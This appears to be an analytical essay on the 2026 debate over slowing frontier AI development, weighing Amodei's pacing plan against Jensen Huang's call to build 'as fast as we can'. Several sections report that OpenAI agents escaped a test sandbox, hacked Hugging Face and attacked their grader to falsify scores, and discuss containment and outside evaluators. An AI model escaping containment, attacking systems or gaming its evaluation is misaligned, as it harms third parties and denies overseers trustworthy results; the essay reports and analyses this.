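Amodei called the embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They would check whether a lab followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. His example of an outside team was METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages of reports on its models, but Amodei wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a passage that Brittney Ball (2026) singles out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Outsiders who can read internal messages and watch a training run are harder to mislead than those who only receive a report.

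Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a lab can report a problem but can't make the lab stop. This is a fair criticism of the first step alone, though Amodei asked governments to make it compulsory. On the day the essay came out, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law requiring tests of frontier models and letting the government block unsafe ones, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

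Karpf argued more broadly that nobody should rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. He pointed out that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. The listing went ahead in November.

### How much slower?

Amodei wrote on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Parekh notes that Amodei also proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

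Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14 days. He had already compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wanted the driver to stop. He had read the September essay as an offer to slow to 50, but now thought the offer was closer to 85.

A rough calculation suggests that the length of the delay depends heavily on the law. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that going from the start of full recursive self-improvement to the level he fears takes six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Both totals probably overstate the real delay, because a lab can keep using its previous model for research while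 it waits.

Others thought even a year or two was far too short. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei continued to call a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One reason he gave was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

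### China and the size of the lead

That reason was already in the September essay, where it limited how much the whole plan could slow AI development. As Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, Amodei thought the democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, the Chinese projects would overtake them and, Amodei wrote, run the alignment risks American companies were trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, he thought, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-run drones.

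The US lead over China limits how long American labs can slow down for safety work, and it may be too short. Huang had told John Hamre in December 2025 that the United States was about six months ahead in frontier models. If that was still roughly true in September, American labs could not slow by the year or two Amodei wanted and stay ahead unless the lead grew or China slowed as well.

As part of his plan for slowing down, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted it to crack down on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in data centres outside China. His plan therefore depended on the export controls that Huang had been arguing against for years.

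Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what counts as a lead. One country might have the best model while the other has AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. An American company could release the best model in September, and a Chinese company could release a better one in October. This is a practical problem for Amodei, because a lab that may slow down only by the length of its lead has to know how long that lead is.

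The request also made the third step harder, because Amodei was asking Beijing to join an agreement while asking Washington to cut off China's chip supply. The two requests are consistent, since governments often negotiate under pressure, but Chinese officials had an obvious reason to see the plan as a way to keep China behind. China's commerce ministry condemned the essay within two days, and Stan's headline summarizes its complaint.

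### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed to

The essay appeared at 10 a.m. New York time. By 7 p.m. the heads of the four biggest American labs had all endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, though what they endorsed differed.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI was formerly called xAI, replied within about an hour with a post that read only "Dario is right". He made no commitments, and Berkowitz adds that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data-centre capacity. Musk had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, as Grech (2026) recalls in *Dario Is Right*. Amodei still thinks that idea was premature. Axios reported that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, which is true only of his time as head of an AI lab.

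Sam Altman of OpenAI went further. In a post reproduced in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said this had been a primary topic among OpenAI's leaders for weeks. He also adopted Amodei's first step, promising to give independent evaluators the same employee-like access. He did not mention a limit on the rate of progress, a law, chip sales or China. In an interview released the same day, he told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Delaying a share sale does not slow model training, but Amodei made no comparable sacrifice.

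OpenAI had already said in August that it would unilaterally slow development of Astra, its newest model, because of cybersecurity concerns.

Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis was the last to respond. He thought the direction was right but the details needed work, and he pointed to his company's proposal for an industry-wide body to set standards for frontier AI. That proposal is closer to Amodei's second step than anything Altman or Musk offered that day.

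Mok found the speed of all this suspicious. He did not doubt that the concern was real, but noted that the lab heads also had competitive, financial and political interests. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote more bluntly that Amodei was making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Strict rules can protect the companies already at the front. But a limit on frontier progress also holds those companies back the most, and Altman and Hassabis would hardly have backed a plan whose main effect was to strengthen Anthropic.

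President Trump rejected the plan as a gift to China, and on 14 September called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech wrote three days later that neither Altman nor Musk had defended pacing since.

### Trump's call to the All-In Summit

On the day of Trump's "sick conspiracy" remark, Huang was interviewed in Los Angeles at the All-In Summit, a conference run by Palihapitiya and his co-hosts on the All-In podcast. Trump phoned him during the interview, and Huang put him on speakerphone. The president told the audience that robots and AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*. Trump added that opposition to AI helped people who did not want America to succeed, possibly including China. Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir."

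Reports differ on whether Huang agreed that the fear was a hoax. Stanciuc writes that he agreed with the president, while Dina, at the same outlet four days later, writes that he declined to adopt the word "hoax". Both can be right. The headline of PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* quotes Huang telling Trump "you saw through all of that", which is agreement without the word. In the Chinese report *黄仁勋发声*, 龙玥 (2026) writes that Huang told the audience afterwards that Trump had seen through the hoax and that it took courage to hold that view with the polls against him, though "hoax" may be the translator's word.

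### "Not science"

The fullest account of what else Huang said on stage is 龙玥's, so most of his argument is available here only in translation. He thought the part of Amodei's essay about safety deserved to be taken seriously, but he said the predictions about the future had no scientific basis and that it was irresponsible for scientists to make them. He objected in particular that when educated people who are called researchers and work in laboratories predict a catastrophe, the public assumes the prediction is based on research.

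Huang had a point about the extinction figures. Nobody can measure how often advanced AI destroys a civilisation, and Hubinger presented his 10% as a personal view. Mok, who takes the danger more seriously than Huang does, also complains that experts give seemingly arbitrary percentages over arbitrary periods, and thinks this mostly hardens the opinions people already hold. But the same objection applies to very low estimates, including the 0% that Huang gave CBS later that week.

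The objection also doesn't address much of Amodei's case. He argued that labs should slow down because of an incident METR had investigated, in which agents attacked another company's computers, and because he could see the speed of research changing at his own company. Neither reason depends on a probability of extinction. Huang told the summit that all the evidence based on science and research pointed the other way, but METR's investigation is evidence that doesn't point that way.

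### Recursive self-improvement as engineering

Huang then disputed Amodei's first reason. He described recursive self-improvement as a collection of sensible techniques and said some people had turned the term into a weapon to suggest that the technology would spiral out of control. The techniques he listed are all in ordinary use. A model can learn from examples in the text it is given, store skills that worked, review its own mistakes, practise on scored tasks, and generate its own training material.

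He gave more detail on one example, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which improves a model without retraining all of it. Much of a model consists of large square grids of numbers, and ordinary training adjusts every number in them. With LoRA, developers leave a grid *W* unchanged and add a correction to it, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*. *B* is a tall, thin grid and *A* is a short, wide one, and multiplying them produces a correction the size of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, developers train only 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in *W*. As Huang described it, a lab improves a model this way for a while, then uses the accumulated experience to retrain the base model.

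Huang was right that nothing in that description is mysterious. But Amodei was worried about who does the work and how fast. AI could take over choosing, testing and combining the techniques on Huang's list even if each one is ordinary.

Huang replied that a company can do recursive self-improvement internally, but must evaluate and test any product it releases and make sure nothing has got worse. He regarded these as basic engineering controls that already exist. This makes each company responsible for the testing, which is consistent with what he had told Axios in July about regulation.

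The Hugging Face incident is hard to reconcile with this confidence. The agents escaped during a test, long before any release, and also attacked the grader. A company that uses test scores to decide whether a product is ready has to be able to trust them, and these agents were trying to falsify theirs. Stronger isolation and graders that agents can't reach may well solve both problems, but Amodei argued that the labs were not giving this engineering the time it needs. Huang almost certainly knew about the incident, since 龙玥 also refers to Nvidia's acquisition of Hugging Face.

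### The list of failed predictions

Huang argued that forecasts of this kind don't deserve belief, and listed several that he said had failed. Some of them had, but he was imprecise about the details.

Huang began by citing a prediction that AI would replace radiologists within five years. The best-known version comes from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still want more radiologists than they can find. Software did become very good at reading certain scans, but radiologists also decide which scans to take, combine the results with the rest of a patient's history and are responsible for the diagnosis. Hinton has since said that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, though employment of radiologists has so far not fallen.

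In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. Huang quoted the prediction as six to twelve months, a looser deadline than Amodei had set for the 90%, and said it was wrong. It was wrong about the world's programmers as a whole, but at the labs it was mostly late. *Anthropic Says Leading AI Labs May Need to Hit the Brakes* (2026), published in June, reports that by Anthropic's own count AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, meaning code that had passed review and gone into its products and tools. The typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. That month Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei made a real error in predicting six months for something that took more than fifteen. But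 a company that dismissed his prediction, as Huang did, would have been worse prepared for 2026 than one that planned on it.

Huang's third example was the prediction that half of entry-level jobs would disappear in six to nine months. This too resembles a statement by Amodei, from May 2025, but Amodei was talking about entry-level office jobs and gave a range of one to five years. Unless Huang had somebody else in mind or the translation is wrong, he shortened the deadline and then said it had passed. Nothing close to half of those jobs had disappeared by late 2026, so the early end of Amodei's range looks badly wrong, but the range extends to 2030.

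He also said that people had once thought GPT-2 and Llama 3 too dangerous to release. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months in 2019 and published it after finding little sign of misuse. In hindsight the caution was excessive, but OpenAI was doing what Huang recommends, which is to hold a product back until the company is satisfied that it is safe.

Huang's list shows that people at AI labs have repeatedly given dates that were too early, which is a reason to doubt Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months for an internet-wide botnet. How much to doubt it is less clear, because Huang picked only failed predictions. The forecasts about radiologists and office workers failed largely because hospitals and employers are slow to change how they work, but a swarm of agents can break into computers without anyone adopting it.

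### When Huang said companies should pace themselves

At the same event, Huang also said that a company that feels out of control should pace itself, which seems inconsistent with his other remarks. Stanciuc's report of 15 September places this comment at the All-In Summit, along with Huang's praise for the courage of an Anthropic whistleblower, presumably Coxon.

The date of Huang's "pace yourselves" remark matters because Dina later used it to show that his position had hardened. Dina's article has August in its headline and "weeks ago" in its text, but it connects the remark with Trump's phone call, which took place on Monday 14 September. CBS published the first excerpt of its interview, with "as fast as we can", on the 18th. The two remarks were therefore at most four days apart, too short a time to suggest that he had gradually changed his mind. More likely he held both views at once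 and stressed whichever suited the question.

His exact words are less certain than the date, because Stanciuc and Dina both paraphrase him. Stanciuc wrote that he said such companies should "pace themselves", and Dina that they should "pause or pace" their work if they felt their company was out of control. Whether he said "pause" makes some difference, since Amodei was asking for less than a pause.

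Both versions of the advice are conditional, and each company decides for itself whether it meets the condition. Amodei wanted evaluators and agreements because a lab under competitive pressure has a strong incentive to conclude that it is in control, and the advice doesn't address that incentive.

Huang seems to have meant the remark as a jab at companies that talk about losing control and keep building, and the criticism was fair. Taken literally, the remark also applied to a good part of the industry. Pachocki had said that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and Amodei had written that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Labs that believed this had reason to slow down under Huang's own rule.

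## The CBS interview: what Huang said about speed and rivals

Jo Ling Kent, the senior business and technology correspondent at CBS News, interviewed Huang for the network's *Sunday Morning* programme. CBS released an excerpt on Friday 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, and broadcast the interview on Sunday the 20th.

### The question and the answer

Kent asked whether AI progress should slow down, and whether slowing might hurt the United States in its competition with China. Huang answered, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else." Free Press Journal quotes that sentence and paraphrases the rest. Huang said that Nvidia would never ship products before they were ready or deliver anything unsafe, and that nobody was asking it to. He said people instead expected the industry to succeed and help drive American prosperity.

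CBS News' headline, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we can"*, confirms the first half of Huang's sentence, but reports differ slightly on the rest. Free Press Journal quotes him as saying "anybody else", while Dina uses "anyone else" in a paraphrase, so "anybody else" is more likely to be what he said. The meaning is the same either way.

Hong, writing the day after the broadcast, quotes a second, more important version of Huang's sentence: "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." Just before that, Huang said that compromising safety "can't happen". Friday's headlines included the call for speed but not this limit.

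Huang's second version contrasts what the industry can do with what it should do, so "as fast as we can" in the first presumably means as fast as engineers, chips and money allow. Amodei could have said the second version himself, since he too wants AI to advance no faster than it should. The two men disagree about whether the labs had passed that speed by September 2026.

### Who "we" are

News outlets interpreted Huang's "we" differently. CBS's article and its video page, *Jensen Huang says we should go "as fast as we can"*, both summarize him as saying that tech companies should push forward. Dina wrote that he meant the industry, while in Free Press Journal's headline he says that the US must move. The interpretation affects who "anybody else" refers to and what Huang was recommending.

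| If "we" means | "Anybody else" would be | Huang's advice would be |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Other chipmakers | Nvidia should improve its chips as fast as it can |
| Each AI company | Other AI companies, American or foreign | No lab should slow down because another lab does |
| The United States | China and other countries | American AI should advance at full speed whatever other countries do |

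Kent had asked about the United States, so Huang most likely meant the country, or its AI companies as a group, by "we." But his promise about shipping was about Nvidia. He probably changed the meaning of "we" between sentences without noticing.

The change matters because Nvidia's promise doesn't cover what the labs build, including OpenAI's and Google's agents. Nvidia mostly sells hardware, and a chip is ready when it runs reliably at the promised speed. The dangers Amodei described come from models that labs train on those chips after delivery. Nvidia now also develops its own AI systems, as Boak (2026) notes in *AP Exclusive*, so its promise does cover some models.

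OpenAI had also just expressed doubts about scaling at full speed. In the week of the interview, it introduced a framework for publicly disclosing cases of misalignment and, according to Free Press Journal, repeated Pachocki's warning about doing so. If Huang's "we" meant American AI companies, one of the biggest of them thought it could not safely follow his advice for long.

### What "irrespective" rules out

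People who defend fast AI development usually point to a rival. On Saturday 19 September, between the excerpt and the broadcast, President Trump posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS," adding that the United States was ahead of China and that he meant to keep it there. If America has to hurry because China is hurrying, it could slow down if China did, or if its lead became long enough. Amodei's plan relies on both possibilities.

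Kent's question gave Huang an opening to make the usual argument that China leaves no choice, but he said instead that going fast was right in itself. In one respect this was more candid, because an executive who points to China avoids responsibility for the pace. Huang has to show that going fast is right, and he can't rely on the claim that somebody worse would get there first.

Huang gave American prosperity as his reason. He had made that case at greater length in June, when he told Boak that a fuller embrace of AI would improve people's lives. He said that people could now do advanced work on a computer without knowing how to program, and that the computing power behind AI was vital to bringing factory jobs back to the United States. This argument doesn't depend on China, because Americans benefit if AI cures a disease or makes a factory more productive, however far behind Chinese labs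 are.

But those benefits come from using AI, and models that already existed could provide much of what Huang described. Labs could keep selling those models under Amodei's plan. The prosperity argument is therefore strong against people who want to keep AI out of hospitals and offices, but weaker against Amodei. Slower development would still delay the larger benefits that better models would presumably bring, but Huang would need to show that a delay of a year or two would do more harm than the safety work would do good.

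Taken literally, "irrespective of anybody else" also rules out slowing down together. Even if Chinese labs offered to slow down and admit inspectors, Huang's words imply that America should still go as fast as it could. Game theorists call a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do a *dominant strategy*, and Huang was treating full speed as one. A country that follows such a strategy has nothing to offer in a negotiation over speed. The Chinese government would have no reason to agree to hold its labs back if it knew that America would not do the same.

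Kent had asked about a rival that keeps going, so Huang may have meant only that China shouldn't set America's pace. He may also have had Amodei and Altman in mind, and meant that their recommendations would not sway him. In April he had told Patel that the United States and China should agree on what not to use AI for. That is consistent with even a literal reading of his CBS remark, because such an agreement would restrict how AI is used without limiting how fast it is developed.

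Another part of the interview suggests that Huang would have opposed a joint slowdown anyway. Hong quotes him saying of the lab leaders, "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." Huang doesn't name the laws in that passage, but he may well have meant competition law, because Amodei had written that rival labs would need the government's help before they could agree to hold back products. A lab doesn't need that help to set its pace without regard to the others.

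Huang also said that the leaders were not asking for more laws. He was wrong about Anthropic, which wanted a new national law on testing frontier models alongside any relief from competition law.

### The 0% claim

Huang also told Kent there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. He called predictions of catastrophe irresponsible. According to the summary of CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he also said they were not based on science, as he had at the All-In Summit on Monday.

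The number is important to the argument because going at full speed whatever others do is easiest to defend if there is no risk. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe at full speed and *q* the chance at a slower pace. Let *L* be the loss if the catastrophe happens and *B* the benefits that people give up by slowing down. As a rough rule, slowing is worthwhile when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *B*.

If *p* is zero, *q* can't be any lower, so the left side can't be more than zero. Slowing then has a downside and no benefit, whatever China does. If *p* is above zero, the benefit of slowing depends heavily on what other countries do. An American slowdown might hardly reduce the risk if Chinese labs carried on, but might reduce it a lot if they slowed down too. Deciding whether America should slow then requires considering what others will do, a question Huang had set aside.

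A very small risk is therefore different from zero, because somebody would still have to weigh it against the downsides of slowing down. The world has about 8 billion people, so if slowing down reduced the chance of everyone dying by one tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million lives on average. That may or may not justify slowing down.

Huang's estimate of zero also covered a shorter period than the call for full speed it has to support. The estimate was about 2030, a little over three years away, while the call had no end date. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covered a decade, most of it after 2030. Both estimates could be right if all the danger falls in the 2030s, although Huang would certainly not accept Hubinger's.

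Huang was also talking only about the end of the world. The world would survive the botnet that Amodei feared, so Huang could be right about 2030 even if labs should slow down, as Amodei believed.

Dina objected that the labs don't use zero. They publish risk estimates and set capability thresholds at which they add safeguards, because they don't know what their next models will do. This is a fair objection to 0% as a forecast, though Huang probably meant it loosely, to reassure a Sunday-morning audience. Many people who take AI risk seriously would also put extinction by 2030 at well under 1%. But rounding even a small probability down to zero isn't harmless when everybody's lives are at stake.

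According to Hong, Huang said that concerns about AI safety were legitimate, and that AI companies should put engineers to work on safety and verification instead of scaring people. He thought AI products could be unsafe but dismissed the idea that AI would end the world, so his promise not to ship unsafe products doesn't contradict his 0% estimate.

His explanation for the warnings was weaker. He said they made no sense to him coming from the people who build AI, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". IANS's *AI poses 'zero' pc risk of world's end by 2030* (2026) reports that he wondered whether the motives were political, commercial or a wish for attention. Huang admitted that he didn't know their motives, but he left out the possibility that the people giving the warnings believe them. Coxon had given up a job at Anthropic that month to warn about AI, which is at least some evidence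 of belief.

### Building fast while selling chips to China

Huang's CBS answer is unusual for him because, before and after it, he usually justified his positions by pointing to competition with other countries. He told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO warns 'China is going to win the AI race'* places that remark just after Trump reserved Nvidia's most advanced chips for American customers, a decision Nvidia disliked. In June 2026 Huang told Boak that the United States could best win the race by being open to competing globally. A month later he warned Washington that policy based on "science fiction" fears could slow AI adoption and weaken America's competitive edge, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026).

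He returned to the theme after the interview. "America must win the global AI competition," he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). (He testified as chief executive. Nvidia's board had reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*.)

Huang's call to build at full speed whatever others do is consistent with wanting America to win. It is also consistent with selling chips to China, because if America's pace shouldn't depend on China's, a faster China is no reason for America to change its own. But Huang says both that America must win and that Nvidia should sell to China, America's main rival. Those two positions conflict if winning means having the more capable AI, because chip sales speed up Chinese labs and shorten the American lead.

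Scarcity makes this worse, because if Mowshowitz was right that a chip sent to China is one an American customer doesn't get, the sales would also slow American labs and conflict with "as fast as we can". Huang's usual answer was that America should be served first. He told the senators that it should always get the most advanced chips before other countries, and more of them. That would prevent the worst of the conflict, but a rule about staying ahead of others is hard to reconcile with "irrespective of anybody else".

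Huang's positions fit together better if winning means that the world uses American technology. The first principle in his Senate statement was that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology. He made a similar argument in 2025, saying that selling into China would spread US technology and extend American influence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China is ‘nanoseconds behind’ the US in chipmaking*. On this view, building fast gives American companies better products, and selling widely gets more people to use them. Gaining a Chinese lab as an Nvidia customer would then count as progress, even if the lab's next model is nearly as good as Anthropic's.

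This position is coherent, and Huang held it long before anyone asked him about pacing. It doesn't address Patel's worry that a customer can use its chips for hacking. It also doesn't require frontier models to improve as fast as possible. American chips and software could spread around the world even if the labs spent more time on safety for a year, as long as the products stayed better than China's.

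Nvidia's commercial interest explains the same positions more simply. It could also explain why Huang avoided the subject of China in his answer to Kent. The more dangerous China appears, the stronger the case for export controls, so a chipmaker that wants to sell there has a reason to justify American speed some other way. This is only a guess about one unscripted sentence, and Huang's talk of winning in front of the senators counts against it, because they were unlikely to relax controls on a rival they feared.

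The two explanations usually lead to the same advice, because Nvidia's chips are American technology and selling more of them spreads it. Distinguishing the explanations would require a case where spreading American technology conflicts with selling Nvidia's chips. The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models comes close. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are part of the American technology stack, but Huang defended their Chinese competitors. He told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use the Chinese models, and he called the models excellent. An American company that switches to a Chinese model gives up an American one and may well run the replacement on Nvidia's chips.

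That suggests Huang cares more about the chip layer than the others, as one would expect given his commercial interest. But he also argued that free models help American companies build more, and he told the senators that open models help researchers examine AI and make it safer. Someone with no financial stake in Nvidia could believe both, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

Huang's positions are consistent if winning means spreading American technology, but Nvidia also stood to profit from all of them. The public record can't show whether he was motivated by the national interest or Nvidia's profits, and after 33 years at the company he may not be able to separate the two himself. A better test would be his support for a policy that helped the United States and cost Nvidia a lot of money. He came closest four days after the broadcast, when *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*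 (Roach, 2026) reported that he wanted labs closed if their experiments were unsafe. But Nvidia would lose chip sales only if a lab actually closed.

### Had Huang reversed himself?

Dina argued in The Next Web on 19 September that Huang's position had hardened within weeks. He had earlier said that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science and that companies should pause or pace themselves if they felt out of control. He now put the risk at zero and wanted the industry to go as fast as it could, which Dina called the opposite of pacing.

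The earlier remarks were only days old. Dina also wrote before the broadcast and acknowledged relying on an excerpt. Hong's quotation from the full interview, that the industry should go no faster than it should, contains much the same exception as the advice to companies that feel out of control. The two remarks are compatible, since someone can support a general limit on speed and also think a company should slow down when it loses control.

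Huang told Kent both that the prediction had no scientific basis and that its probability was zero. The first claim means that nobody has good evidence for the prediction, while the second, stronger claim means that it is false. Huang moved from the first to the second without giving any new evidence.

Huang's other appearances that week seem consistent with his call for speed. On Tuesday 15 September, he and Amodei attended Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce. 박종원 (2026) reports in *AI 속도조절론에 선 그은 엔비디아* that Huang took the opposite side from Amodei on pacing. IANS adds that at the conference Huang opposed new laws specific to AI and said safety was an engineering job for each company. He had been calling for speed since at least 2025, when he spoke to Thompson.

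Huang's position seems to have hardened over several months. In January 2026 he complained on a podcast that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world, but also said it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the pessimists or the optimists entirely, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'*. In June he told Boak that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards. By mid-September he was arguing against new AI laws and putting the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at zero.

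Even this may be mostly a change of tone. In July Huang wanted standards for AI in medicine or transport, which is consistent with opposing a law aimed at AI in general. The circumstances had also changed since January, when he was talking about a debate between commentators. By September, some of Nvidia's largest customers were proposing to slow down.

He kept his exception for unsafe work in the days after the broadcast. On 23 September, Dina reported that he had told Ezra Klein that labs unable to control their models shouldn't ship them. Roach's report about closing unsafe labs came a day later. By the 29th, he was arguing that safety and development had to speed up together, according to The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang — AI Safety and Development Must Accelerate Together* (2026). If they can, "as fast as we can" and "not faster than we should" are the same speed. Pachocki and Amodei,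 however, were asking for a slowdown because safety work in their own labs was not keeping up.

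## The Ezra Klein interview: build fast, release only what is under control

On Wednesday 23 September 2026, three days after the CBS broadcast, The New York Times published a podcast interview with Huang by its columnist Ezra Klein. Kent had asked Huang how fast AI development should go, but Klein was more interested in what a lab should do when it loses control of something it is still building. Huang therefore had to explain what his promise about safe products would require of companies other than Nvidia.

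### Klein's questions and Huang's answers

Much of the conversation was about the OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. According to Dina, Huang said the incident revealed two engineering problems. One was containment, which requires testers to run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment where software can't reach anything outside. The other was alignment, by which he meant setting rules for how software may pursue its goal.

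That description suits ordinary software, because a programmer can write a prohibition into the code. A lab can train a model not to hack strangers, but the lab finds out how well the training worked only when a situation tests the model. Huang made roughly the same point about robotaxis. Dellinger (2026), in *Jensen Huang Says if AI Companies Can't Contain Their Models*, quotes his advice, "Don't ship it," to engineers who have no idea how to handle some difficult road condition "because these cars are not programmed, they're trained".

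Huang then considered a lab that cannot contain its experiments, so that a model under test will escape and damage the world. In that case, he said, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down". It is unclear who "we" refers to. A lab could close itself, but one that has lost control of its experiments is a poor judge of when to close.

He gave two reasons for closing such a lab: the damage to humanity would be too great, and the company could face civil or even criminal liability. Dellinger complains that Huang was trusting the free market to protect everyone, and would have preferred him to say that human life is worth more than profit. That is a little unfair, since Huang mentioned humanity first. But liability is a weak safeguard here. It mostly applies after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it owns, so once the damage exceeds what the company is worth, a worse disaster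 costs its shareholders nothing extra.

Klein then brought up a letter signed by more than 1,300 lab employees, who wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. This was hard for Huang to answer because he was relying on each lab to hold back its own products.

"These are companies with agency," Huang replied. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) also quotes him saying he couldn't accept that "around 400 million" Americans were pushing the labs to launch untested products. The public probably isn't pushing them, but the employees were writing about pressure from competitors. Huang is right that a chief executive can still decide to wait, but a lab that waits alone will probably lose customers to competitors.

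Huang also found it strange that companies wanted exemptions from antitrust and product liability law to slow down, and said the request was new to him. It is unclear which request about product liability he meant. The companies did have reason to worry about antitrust law. TechSpot reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were already facing a lawsuit over an agreement to slow AI development. The plaintiffs called the agreement self-serving and said it was meant to limit competition. Huang thought the government already had enough law and should "apply it."

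Huang did support parts of the employees' letter, including its call for outside safety auditors. He said that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most labs put 80% into making models more capable. He expected the labs' ratio to flip, and thought the compute they use for evaluation could grow tenfold.

Chipmakers verify so much because they can't repair a chip after manufacturing it. They can also check the design against a specification of what the chip should do. Nobody has written such a specification for a general AI model, so a lab that copied Nvidia's ratio would learn a lot about its model without getting the same assurance.

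The flip's effect on the speed of development depends on how a lab achieves it. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 80 for capability and 20 for evaluation. If the total stays the same, flipping the ratio cuts capability work to 20 units, a quarter of its previous level. That would probably slow the lab more than anything Amodei had proposed. If the lab instead keeps 80 units for capability and increases evaluation tenfold, to 200, evaluation makes up about 71% of the new total of 280. Huang presumably had something like this in mind. The lab would then need almost three times as much compute, much of it probably from Nvidia.

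Klein also asked about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI destroys society. Dina reports the estimate as 10%, and Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reports it as 10% to 20%. Huang answered, "I would tell Geoff that it's irresponsible to say all that." He said the number was not grounded in science or research, and that coming from a scientist didn't make it scientific. He again mentioned Hinton's old advice about radiologists, and called the record of people who predict catastrophe "horrible".

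Hinton had told CNN in August that such estimates amount to a "wild guess", so he and Huang agree that nobody has calculated the number. They disagree about whether a scientist should state it anyway. Huang thinks stating it causes harm, for example by scaring young people away from college. But he described young people fearing that AI would leave graduates without jobs, which is a different prediction from Hinton's.

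Two days later TechRadar published Lance Ulanoff's opinion piece *8 wild quotes from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's latest interview*. Ulanoff calls Huang about as disconnected from other people's experience as anyone can be, and notes that he has been a billionaire since 1999. This criticism has no bearing on whether sandboxes work, and Ulanoff admits that some of Huang's opponents are billionaires too. It is more relevant to Huang's remark about students. Somebody choosing a degree has far more to lose than Huang does from a jobs forecast that is wrong in either direction, and may reasonably want to hear the pessimistic forecasts as well.

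Reports differ on what Huang dismissed as a "distraction". According to TechSpot, it was the calls for new AI rules. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, applies the word to fears that AI poses an existential threat, and notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the United Nations about such risks at the time.

### A test at the point of release

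Huang's answers here and in the CBS interview amount to a rule. A lab may develop AI as fast as it can, but it may release a model only when the model is under control. The only limit on the speed of development is that a lab must stop altogether if it cannot contain its experiments.

Huang may have suggested one more condition. *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决* (董静, 2026) reports him as saying that Nvidia would never provide computing power to systems whose evaluation leaves humans out. If the report is accurate, this condition could restrict development too, and Nvidia could enforce it by refusing to sell. But the remark is a one-line paraphrase in Chinese, and Huang may have meant something narrower.

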